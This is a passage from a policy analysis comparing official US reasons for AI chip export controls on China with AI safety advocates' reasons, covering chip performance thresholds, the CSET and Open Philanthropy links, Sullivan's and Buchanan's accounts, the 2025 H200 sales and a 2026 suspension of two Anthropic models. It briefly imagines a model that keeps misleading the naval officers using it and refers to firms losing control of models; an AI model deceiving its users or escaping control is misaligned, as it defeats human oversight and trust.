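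| How withholding chips helps | The Chinese armed forces and police get weaker AI and slower supercomputers | Careful developers gain time, fewer competitors race them, and inspectors can count the chips |
| US developers | Companies to protect from theft | A source of danger, like developers anywhere |
| Grounds for lifting the control | China stops being a military threat, or exporters can reliably keep chips from its armed forces | Researchers learn to make advanced AI safe, or governments can enforce a joint agreement |

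BIS's grounds for lifting the control are inferred from its reasons, and BIS has not promised to act on them. Kendler (2022), a BIS official, repeated the National Security Advisor's view in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, a briefing for exporters on the first rule. In that view, a "relative" advantage in advanced chips was no longer enough, and the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible", an aim with no obvious end. Supporters of the lead-time argument also want a large lead, but they want it so that developers can use some of it up.

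### The shared fears and the remainder

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and many advocates both fear that AI will help non-experts make weapons, and both worry about surveillance and cyberattacks. BIS had already included cyberattacks, as the last item, in an October 2023 list of military uses for frontier models.

Suppose Chinese naval officers use an AI model to plan a blockade of Taiwan, and the model does what they ask. For BIS this is close to the worst case, but a researcher who worries only about alignment would find nothing wrong with the model. If the model instead kept misleading the officers, BIS would have slightly less to fear from the blockade, but the alignment researcher would be alarmed. Chinese progress in making AI reliable therefore eases concerns about alignment, but it can also make AI more useful to the Chinese navy.

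BIS's reasons also do not cover the case in which an American company loses control of a model it is testing. Keeping chips from China does not directly prevent this, and helps only if the company uses its longer lead to find faults before they cause such a loss of control.

Many advocates also fear racing itself, while BIS, in its preambles, treats the competition as something the United States has to win. Misalignment, loss of control and racing are thus the main fears that advocates have but BIS has not given as reasons for the controls.

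### What the October 2023 thresholds measure

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their speed, so the thresholds are a useful check on its reasons. In October 2023 it set the main limit at a "total processing performance" of 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the score like this:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Manufacturers already count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so anyone can calculate the score by multiplying a chip's advertised speed by the bit length.

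According to NVIDIA's datasheet, its A100 processor performs 312 trillion operations a second in AI work using 16-bit numbers. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above 4,800, so an exporter needs a licence to send an A100 to China.

The 2022 rule had almost the same speed test, 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which also comes to 4,800. But Kendler explained that BIS then restricted a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 met both conditions. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* recounts that Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for China with slower connections. The blogger daydreamatnight (2022) lists both chips at 312 trillion operations a second, but the A800 has eight links of 50 gigabytes a second, for a total of 400, while the A100 has twelve, for a total of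 600. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could therefore sell the A800 to Chinese customers without a licence unless another restriction applied, such as the one on supercomputers.

BIS found that slower links did not make the A800 much less useful for training large models, even though chips constantly exchange results during training. It concluded that chips below the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in 2023 it dropped the connection test. The A800's score of 4,992 was then enough on its own to make it subject to a licence.

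BIS also added a test of "performance density", which is a chip's score divided by the area of its advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily reports that officials said this test would capture the A800 and the faster H800, though the arithmetic shows that BIS didn't need it for the A800. The test matters more for smaller chips, because BIS feared that Chinese companies would buy them in larger numbers and combine them. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a score of only 1,600 needs a full licence if its density is at least 5.92.

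A hypothetical chip with a score of 2,500 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 2,500 ÷ 400 = 6.25, so it needs a full licence. Two of these chips would match an A100. If the same performance took 800 square millimetres, the density would be about 3.1, and the exporter would only have to notify BIS before shipping the chip to China. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes density as a rough measure of how advanced a chip is. Newer designs do more work in less space, usually with less energy, which makes training large models cheaper.

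Nvidia apparently also designed its next Chinese products around these numbers. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives alleged figures for three of them. The H20 scored 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 for the lighter controls. The L20 had a density of 3.13, just under another limit of 3.2, and the L2 scored 1,544, just under 1,600. Companies can do this because BIS publishes exact limits, which also let exporters know whether they are breaking the law.

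### Why the thresholds fit both sets of reasons

Nobody can tell from these numbers who will use a chip or for what purpose. Kendler told exporters that BIS had based the controls on chips' technical features, not on a definition of AI. Even so, the features BIS chose are the ones that matter for training large AI models.

The A100, for example, is over the limit of 4,800 because of its speed at the less precise arithmetic that developers use for AI. Scientific simulations, including those of nuclear explosions, generally need more precise 64-bit numbers. According to daydreamatnight's table, the A100 performs 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which would give a score of only 19.5 × 64 = 1,248. BIS dealt with simulation more directly in a separate control on supercomputers, which applies to machines that can perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second within a given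 space.

The chip threshold fits BIS's military reason only if large AI models are useful to armed forces. BIS said in 2023 that they were useful for planning, targeting, missile guidance and other tasks, which is plausible. The threshold fits the surveillance reason less well, since police can recognise faces with far less computing than it takes to train a frontier model. It fits the safety reasons if the most dangerous AI systems will be the largest ones, because a government that wants to delay those systems would then have reason to restrict the chips needed to train them. Neither BIS nor the safety advocates can directly measure the danger they fear, so both use computing power as a proxy.

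The thresholds extend further than concern about frontier models would require. CSET examined more than 100 chips and found that the 2023 rule also covered powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre ones. Under the rule, suppliers had to notify BIS before exporting Nvidia's RTX 4090, a processor for video games, to China. The wider coverage makes sense as a precaution against workarounds, which either a military planner or a safety advocate might want.

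The rules about customers fit the official reasons better than the safety reasons. CSET expected BIS to approve a licence for the French company OVHcloud to use Nvidia's H100 chips in Saudi Arabia, and to refuse one for a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba there. Either company could train the same model on those chips. Worry about the Chinese state would give BIS a clear reason to treat them differently. A safety advocate would have to justify the difference by showing that Alibaba was the less careful developer, and BIS did not ask about that.

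### How a military reason leads to a country-wide control

BIS could refuse Alibaba without any evidence that the company works for the Chinese armed forces. Chinese critics see such refusals as a sign of containment. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a University of Oxford thesis, offers another explanation based on "dual-use distinguishability", which is how easily one government can tell another country's military uses of a technology from its civilian ones. When a government can't tell them apart, it treats civilian buyers as possible military ones, so a concern about the armed forces alone leads to controls on the whole country.

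How easily civilian and military uses can be told apart depends partly on the technology, because a processor has more uses than a missile casing. Kot argues that it also depends on the other country's economy. Civilian and military users are harder to tell apart when the government can easily direct private companies and when civilian industry has close ties to the armed forces. This helps explain why Washington worries less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress.

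Kot tests the idea against the history of US controls on China. In the 1990s the United States tried to distinguish between civilian and military users. From 1996, American companies could sell Chinese civilian buyers computers capable of up to 7 billion theoretical operations a second without a licence, but the limit for military buyers was 2 billion. A 2007 rule kept the general policy of approving exports for civilian uses and refusing those that would directly and significantly help the armed forces. As late as 2020, about 98 per cent of US exports of controlled dual-use goods to China were shipped without a licence.

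The distinction then became harder to maintain. Under Xi Jinping, the Chinese government promoted military-civil fusion and strengthened its hold over private companies. Washington responded by adding more Chinese organisations to the Entity List. By Kot's count, the number listed for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. But a listed company can import goods through a new company, and checking who ends up using them is slow and expensive. In October 2022 BIS applied its chip controls to the whole country.

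Kot explains well how an official who didn't want to hold back the Chinese economy could still end up restricting most of it, but his evidence that this happened is weaker. He studied one country and relied mostly on English-language sources, including American writing about military-civil fusion, so he may have measured Washington's suspicions better than China's practice. Hostility could also have come first and made every Chinese company look suspicious. In the 1980s, the United States helped China build up its forces against the Soviet Union, and nobody in Washington much minded whether a buyer was civilian or military until relations worsened.

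American officials have also misjudged companies, or at least failed to defend their judgements. The Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi and the sensor maker Hesai from a list of Chinese military companies after they challenged their listings in court. Some analysts thought the Pentagon did so to avoid revealing classified evidence. Kot also cites research that public and private defence work are more closely mixed in the United States than in China. By the same reasoning, Beijing could treat every American AI company as part of the US armed forces.

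The advocates also have a distinguishability problem, because outsiders can't easily tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, but different evidence would solve it. An official worried about the Chinese military needs to know where a company's chips and models end up, while someone worried about loss of control needs to know how the company tests its models and what it does when a test goes badly.

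### Two ways of talking about AI

BIS and the advocates also use different language. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) studies 25 American "speech acts", texts by which influential people and institutions try to shape how the public sees AI. The texts came from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. Securitisation means presenting something as a security matter so that unusual measures seem justified. The term resembles the Chinese critics' "pan-securitisation", but scholars use it without assuming that the danger is exaggerated.

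The researchers marked passages in the texts with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They counted how often each code appeared, noted which codes appeared together, and then read the passages in context. They distinguished threat arguments from risk arguments. In a threat argument, the speaker says a specific enemy endangers something and calls for urgent, exceptional action. In a risk argument, the speaker says harm could come from many causes and wants rules and monitoring to reduce it.

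American government texts contained both "regulation" and "militarization" codes. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up about 20 per cent of the codes and "militarization" under 2 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the President, "regulation" made up about 3 per cent and "militarization" about 11 per cent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from each institution's job. They also considered whether it depended on which party was in power, but had too few texts to tell.

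Most of the technical and scientific texts presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. One was the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety were similar, but called for international rules more than emergency measures. In one exception, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2024 of protecting the "free world" against rivals such as China, much as Amodei would a few months later.

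The most useful result for comparing the reasons is how often codes appeared together. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" only once. In these texts, discussion of catastrophe was mostly separate from discussion of enemies.

The study uses a small sample of 25 texts that the researchers chose themselves, and one long report full of references to China can affect the totals a good deal. It also covers AI in general, not chip controls. Both researchers work for an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, which may influence their preference for arguments about risks over arguments about threats. Still, they found that the same measure can address both concerns. If Washington makes AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese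 spies, it also keeps the weights from terrorists.

### What each set of reasons predicts

Both BIS's reasons and the safety reasons support limiting chips, so one can't tell from the limit alone which set motivates the US government. The two sets lead to different expectations about other decisions, but mainly when the safety concern is alignment, loss of control or racing. An advocate who mostly wants to keep powerful AI from Beijing would expect nearly the same policy as BIS.

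The official and safety reasons differ most clearly in what they would require of American companies. A government that restricted chips to gain time for safety would want its own developers to use that time, so it would probably require them to test their models, admit outside inspectors or slow down when a test revealed a serious problem. BIS's reasons justify requiring American companies to protect their models from theft and refuse dangerous customers, but not requiring them to slow down.

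A Chinese developer that could prove its models were safe would be another good test. It might let foreign inspectors watch its training runs, publish its test results and keep its weights secure. If Washington were concerned about alignment, it would have reason to exempt this developer from the controls, and the offer of chips might persuade others to take the same steps. If Washington were concerned about the Chinese armed forces, it would still withhold the chips, because a safe and reliable model would be more useful to those forces.

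The reverse case is a Chinese company that could prove it had no military customers and that nobody could move its chips elsewhere. BIS's reasons would then favour a licence, at least if the company's models could not reach the armed forces by some other route. Somebody worried about loss of control would still object if the company was using the chips to rush a frontier model into service without testing it. They would also object to a developer in Britain or Japan that did the same, though BIS would have little military reason to refuse a licence there.

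The two sets of reasons would also lead to different controls on weaker technology. A chip that guides a missile may be far too slow to train a large model. BIS would still want to keep it from the Chinese armed forces, but restricting it would not affect whether anyone loses control of an advanced AI system.

Suppose China and the United States agreed to limit the training of the largest models, and inspectors could check the data centres on both sides. An advocate who supported the controls to buy time or to get such an agreement would have good reason to favour relaxing them. BIS would still face a Chinese military that wanted better weapons, so it could reasonably keep every restriction.

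## Whether safety concerns shaped rules that do not mention them

The chip limits fit both the official reasons and the AI safety reasons, so nobody can tell from the limits alone whether the officials behind them had safety in mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not mention alignment or loss of control in the preamble to its 2022 rules, but some of the officials who pressed for the controls had come from a research centre whose main funder was worried about accidents with advanced AI.

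There are at least three possible reasons the rules do not mention AI safety. Officials may not have shared the concern. Some may have shared it but cited only the purposes the statute allows. Or officials with different worries may have agreed on one policy, and BIS may have written down only the reasons they all accepted.

These explanations should leave different evidence. If officials were never concerned about AI safety, they would probably still describe the controls in terms of national power after leaving office. If the statute kept them from citing safety, someone might remember lawyers removing a safety argument. If a coalition supported the controls, its members should have visibly different reasons for doing so, and AI safety mattered only if it was a reason for at least one of them.

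### The money and the people

The research centre was CSET, at Georgetown University. The US grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million in January 2019 to set it up, and explains why on a page of its website, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and about $38.9 million, brought the total to nearly $102 million.

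The foundation's reasons for supporting CSET were almost the opposite of wanting to outrun China. It thought national security officials were too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It counted accidents and arms-race dynamics among the most important risks from advanced AI, and feared that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make them much worse. It hoped that better-informed officials would take these dangers seriously. Its listed goals for CSET were to assess technology in other countries, write for policymakers and train people for policy jobs, and did not include restricting exports.

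CSET has said that experts shape its research agenda and that its funding does not tie researchers to short-term projects. CSET has an interest in saying so, but nothing on the foundation's page contradicts it. The grants are therefore good evidence that people worried about AI accidents paid for the research, but not that they dictated its conclusions.

CSET also reported that former staff had joined the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, held a senior post in the science office in 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy had called him "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies". Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's first fellows, became a White House adviser on AI. Saif Khan, who studied the chip industry at CSET, joined the National Security Council in April 2021.

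### What they recommended beforehand

A month before he joined, Khan advised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on US policy for chips and AI. In *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* (Khan 2021), he warned that China was on course to become the world's largest chip manufacturer. He asked for the United States and its allies to agree on tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, so that "democracies lead in advanced chips and that they are used for good".

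He then called AI "fragile and error-prone" and said that using it in critical systems without checking that it was trustworthy posed "grave risks". He recommended joint research with allies on AI safety, better testing, and work with competitors, including China, to "avoid races to the bottom". He also wanted tight controls on exports to human rights abusers, such as Chinese companies using AI for surveillance.

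Khan's testimony shows that an official who later worked on the controls cared about AI safety before he joined the government. But he did not connect that concern to the chip controls. He proposed research, testing and talks to deal with unreliable AI, and he supported restricting equipment because he thought democracies should lead. A "fragile and error-prone" system, such as a hospital program that misreads scans, is also a more ordinary problem than one that escapes human control.

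The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Matheny served, made similar recommendations that same month. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* reports that the commission wanted to protect American and allied chipmaking technology and to make the longstanding practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind a formal policy. CSET says the commission cited its research, so there is a documented link between the centre and an official recommendation, but the aim reported in the news was to prevent Chinese dominance. A commission official described its main method of protection as "to run faster", which is what Open Philanthropy had been nervous about.

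### Two accounts of the influence

*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a May 2023 article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, uses these links to argue that longtermists were "key players" in the October 2022 controls. Longtermists consider protecting people in the distant future a central moral priority, and many worry about human extinction. The article's evidence is mostly where people worked and what they had recommended. Matheny, for example, had urged Congress in 2020 to restrict chipmaking equipment, and his White House job would have included advising on export controls.

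That makes it likely that Matheny gave such advice, but doesn't show what he said or whether it changed anything. The article also treats BIS's language about supercomputers, nuclear weapons and missiles as a sign of longtermist influence. This is weak evidence, because a Pentagon official with no interest in longtermism would have written much the same. Jacobin also says that longtermists are motivated by a fear of advanced AI "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes", which is different from a fear that nobody will be able to control it.

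Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology and a critic of the controls, focuses more on ideas than on careers. In his essay for The Cairo Review, he traces compute governance to people working on AI alignment. He writes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early papers on openness in AI helped suggest the idea, and that the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* drew attention to compute as a key factor. Jack Clark, who contributed to the report, later co-founded Anthropic.

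According to Triolo, these people first wanted to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 their focus shifted to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argues, without citing a document or witness, that former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the policy and "heavily influenced" Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor.

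If Triolo is right, the alignment researchers supplied a method, restricting compute, and officials applied it for their own reason. He also names a second origin of the controls, the idea of "choke points" in supply chains, which owed little to AI safety. Sullivan has credited the first Trump administration with pioneering that approach. In The Wire China's interview *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, he pointed to its success in keeping the most advanced chip-printing machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, out of China. The government was therefore restricting chip technology before the CSET group arrived, though the group's arrival may explain why the next step targeted AI.

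### Sullivan's speech and his later explanations

Sullivan announced the new approach on 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said that the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He considered this out of date, and argued that some technologies, including advanced processors and memory chips, were so fundamental that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Kendler later repeated this line to exporters.

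Sullivan's position went further than the commission's 2021 proposal, which would have formalised a two-generation gap, and further than BIS's preamble, which mostly concerned particular military and police uses. Sullivan did name such uses. He wanted to stop competitors from turning American technology "against us or their own people", and he listed AI among the computing technologies driving military modernisation. But he also presented leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy as a national security aim in its own right. He added that export controls on Russia had shown that such measures could "impose costs on adversaries". He did not mention alignment, accidents or time for safety research.

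After leaving office, Sullivan put more emphasis on AI. He told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything". Compute was central to that, he said, so a lead in chips would help the United States keep its lead in AI, "particularly for national security applications". He made this claim in hindsight, but the speech supports it to some extent, since it placed AI in one of the three groups of technologies that he expected to matter most.

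In August 2025 he described the purpose more fully in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an interview on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the "original impetus" was to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could use to gain a national security advantage. This included weapons systems and "super powerful AI that gives you a massive military and intelligence advantage". He wanted the United States to win the race to that kind of AI. When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked whether Washington was denying Chinese people AI doctors, Sullivan said it was not trying to and that he did not believe the controls would do so in practice.

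Sullivan said little to Labenz about losing control of AI. He sorted the effects of AI into security, economics, society and existential questions, and called the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment". When Labenz said he was more worried about them, Sullivan replied that he did take them seriously but felt less equipped to answer them than to deal with immediate problems such as cyberattacks. He thought that solving those problems would prepare governments for "misalignment" later. If he set loss of control aside in 2025, when it was a common subject in Washington, it probably did not decide his policy in 2022.

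Sullivan's account of how officials set the strictness of the controls suggests the same. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, from November 2025, he said they had to consider the risk of Chinese retaliation, avoid restricting ordinary commercial technology, and win support from allies, industry and a divided government. He did not mention anyone asking how much time alignment research needed, which officials would also have had to ask if they wanted the controls to buy time for it.

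### The officials who made the case for compute

Buchanan has given the fullest account of how the policy began. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he says that he, Khan, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. Their best technical evidence was a 2020 paper by Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. It described "scaling laws", the regular way models improve as developers use more compute. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, seemed to confirm the pattern.

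Buchanan says Sullivan and other senior staff "heard us out" while most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Triolo's essay lacks this kind of testimony from a participant. Buchanan's account supports Triolo's claim that staff influenced Sullivan, and shows that some of their evidence came from researchers who would become prominent safety advocates. But Buchanan says the group was convinced of the importance of compute. He does not say that they wanted to slow China down so that researchers could solve alignment.

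Buchanan also talks about the reasons the government gave:

> "When we justified them, we talked about nuclear weapons, cryptologic modeling"

He says they justified the controls by such uses of the chips "before even considering really powerful AI systems". In his view, everything in that justification was true, and the controls were a good policy "independent of AGI considerations". So the group expected AI to become much more powerful, but it defended the controls with reasons that a sceptic about AI could accept. This is the clearest evidence that the officials who designed the controls had a reason they did not rely on in public, though that reason was the power of future AI, which is only partly a safety concern.

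At one point Buchanan makes a case similar to the lead-time argument. He says the best defence of a lead in compute is that "it buys us time", and that if the United States does not use the time, "we get zero points". He wants to use it to get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies before a rival does, whereas a safety advocate might want developers to use it to slow down. He compares the danger of wasting the lead to the experience of Britain and France, which invented the tank in the First World War but saw Germany use it better in the Second.

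In an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he had said more broadly that the Biden administration was "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office. He described its successors' task as one of national security and economic strength. This again shows that he expected very powerful AI, but not whether he feared losing control of it.

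Other members of the group have spoken in similar terms. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that he had worked on export control policy at the White House and that he considered the controls critical to keeping American leadership in AI. Chhabra, who now speaks for Anthropic, explains in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the company emphasises export controls "because we think hardware is our advantage for the next several years". Buchanan says he advises Anthropic too. The Anthropic roles show that the officials and the company get on well and agree about China, but they are weak evidence of what anyone was thinking in 2022, since a company that favours export controls would want to hire people who had designed them.

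### Which explanation fits best

The simplest explanation is that officials did not share the concern. This fits Sullivan well, because although he had heard of the concern and says AI demonstrations early in his time in office made an impression on him, he consistently explains the controls in terms of national advantage. The explanation fits some of his staff less well. Khan had told the Senate that AI safety needed work, and a foundation had backed Matheny partly because of his interest in such risks.

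The idea that the statute kept these officials from mentioning safety has the least support. In these interviews, neither Sullivan nor Buchanan describes lawyers removing a safety argument. In January 2025, BIS wrote about time for "safety mitigations" and risks to "public safety" under the same Act, so the law evidently allowed such language. Officials may still have been more cautious in 2022, when many readers would have seen a rule that cited runaway AI as science fiction. But that would be a political reason for silence, and it would have applied regardless of the statute.

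A coalition of people with different views explains more of the evidence. Buchanan says the controls went through a slow process involving several agencies, and Sullivan told ChinaTalk that he had to organise a government "that has very different views on this". In that situation, it is useful to have a reason that nobody in the room would dispute, such as nuclear weapons. People with no apparent interest in alignment have supported the policy ever since. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official, defended export controls to the Senate as a way to preserve "America's technological, economic, and national-security advantages".

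This explanation would fit almost any policy. To show that safety was one of the coalition's reasons, one would need evidence that a member wanted the controls because of it. The interviews and testimony show only that some officials supported the controls because they expected AI to become a great source of national power, while BIS stressed more familiar military uses. In his 2026 essay, Triolo likewise says that the "deeper argument" officials make is about a race to superintelligence, and he thinks they expect the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. He doesn't name the officials, but his description is close to what Sullivan said in 2025.

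The rules therefore most likely came from a coalition whose main unstated reason was how powerful it expected AI to become. Concern about alignment may have been a private reason for a few members. All the interviews took place after AI had become a major political subject, when the speakers had reputations to defend, so the members' memos from 2021 and 2022 could change this judgement.

### What proof of influence would change

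Suppose an archive releases a confidential memo from early 2022 in which a White House official urges Sullivan to restrict chips so that researchers have time to solve alignment. The memo would be strong evidence that the official was sincere, because the official would not have written a confidential memo to deceive the Chinese Foreign Ministry and would have given the safety reason before there was any policy to defend. The claim that safety talk is a cover for containment would then be wrong about at least that official.

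The same memo would embarrass BIS, because it would show that the preamble omitted one of the rule's purposes. Chinese critics who cite the links between funders, think tanks and officials would be right that Washington had left out a reason, but that reason would be a fear of AI accidents that would harm Chinese cities too.

If the memo exists, it would show only why one official supported the controls. Sullivan could have read it, ignored the part about alignment and approved the policy because of the Chinese armed forces. If no such memo exists, safety advocates may still be sincere in supporting a policy that other people designed for a different purpose.

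## What US decisions since late 2025 show about motive

Any memos from 2021 and 2022 may stay secret for decades, but a government also reveals something about its motives when it has to choose between its aims. No single motive explains three decisions Washington has made since December 2025: it offered China faster chips, shut foreigners out of two American AI models for 18 days, and made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

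### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell China Nvidia's H200 chip and AMD's comparable MI325X. In return the US government would take a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as the law firm ArentFox Schiff reports. None of these benefits concerns the Chinese armed forces or the dangers of AI. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

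The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a national security version of the same reason in the January 2026 rule that carried out the decision, calling the change necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". BIS had already cited American leadership in 2023 as a reason to keep the controls narrow. In 2026 it used the same argument to open the way for chips with up to 21,000 units of total processing performance, more than four times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule required a full licence.

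The military reason remains in the new rule as a condition of sale. An exporter has to certify that the sale doesn't break the existing rules on military users, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. These conditions are hard to reconcile with BIS's 2022 argument that military-civil fusion hid the final use of a chip. BIS did not explain in the new rule what had changed in China. Officials may trust the screening more than they did, or they may have decided that some leakage was acceptable.

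Chipmakers may sell China up to half as many of a given chip as they ship to US customers. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could sell China up to 500,000. If the Chinese military needed 10,000 of those, it would have to divert only 2 per cent.

BIS also required exporters to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones or use up factory capacity that American customers needed. It wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing would "not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Because this aim concerns relative strength, a Chinese critic could fairly call it mild containment. But it is much less ambitious than Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible", since China could buy many chips and still have fewer than the United States.

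The rule's routing requirement makes little military sense. An H200 made in Taiwan and flown directly to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, but the same chip gets case-by-case review if it goes through the United States first. Sending it through the United States lets an American laboratory check its specifications. It also lets the government collect its 25 per cent, which Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) describes as an import fee.

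The laboratory checks only whether the chip is as fast as the exporter claims, and nobody has to check how the Chinese buyer trains or tests its models. If the controls were meant to promote alignment, the government could have offered H200s first to Chinese developers that published safety tests or admitted inspectors, but BIS asked for neither. The sale also gives up some of the lead that safety advocates want American developers to use to develop AI more cautiously.

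Commercial motives, together with a belief that American companies stay ahead by selling widely, therefore best explain the H200 decision. The decision counts against the claim that Washington always puts containment first. Writing about the H20, Lu and Cai answered that sales can also hold China back, and Beijing may have seen the H200 the same way. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report that Beijing tried to steer demand to Chinese chipmakers by discouraging Chinese laboratories from buying the H200, although it was better than the domestic chips available to them.

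### The argument about superintelligence

Former Biden officials were furious about the decision. Sullivan called it "nuts" and told The New York Times, "We are literally handing away our advantage." In January 2026, Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked in Foreign Affairs whether AI would advance quickly towards superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at all intellectual tasks) or level off for a long time. Brookings took up that question the next month in defending the decision.

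If superintelligence is near, the first country to build it might gain a permanent advantage, and rivals would struggle to copy the technology quickly. Delaying a rival by even a few years would justify strict controls. Sullivan and Feldman wanted to tighten the controls at every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". If progress levels off, the leading models would become very similar and a delay would be worth far less. The controls would still shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.

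Brookings thought that progress was levelling off and wrote that scaling up data and computing power seemed to have "hit a wall". It also pointed out that the Chinese company Zhipu had built a model with coding abilities similar to those of American models using only Chinese chips.

That forecast now looks wrong. Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April, and by June it was describing the latest version as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. This removes much of the reason Brookings gave for relaxing the controls, though it does not prove that superintelligence is close. Brookings also neglects the official reasons of 2022. A computer that simulates nuclear explosions is dangerous whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, so someone who accepted BIS's original case could want strict controls even if AI stopped improving.

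Supporters of the controls have mostly disputed the forecast rather than the logic. Amodei argued in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that scaling could produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years, and called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines. He was still asking for the restrictions in September (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

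Brookings also addresses why the controls began, quoting Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that "the real cause" of the 2022 rule was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. This agrees with Buchanan's account. In this debate, though, superintelligence is a prize for the country that reaches it first, and Brookings does not discuss whether anyone could control it. Neither Trump nor Kessler justified the H200 sales by saying that superintelligence was far off, so the Brookings argument defends their policy but is poor evidence of their motive.

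### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The next decision concerned the models themselves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

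Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China. Unlike a published rule, the letter has no preamble, so readers have to piece together the official reasons from its text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, and from officials' later statements.

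Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain what those services would do with the models. He also applied the order to every foreign national, including those from allied countries.

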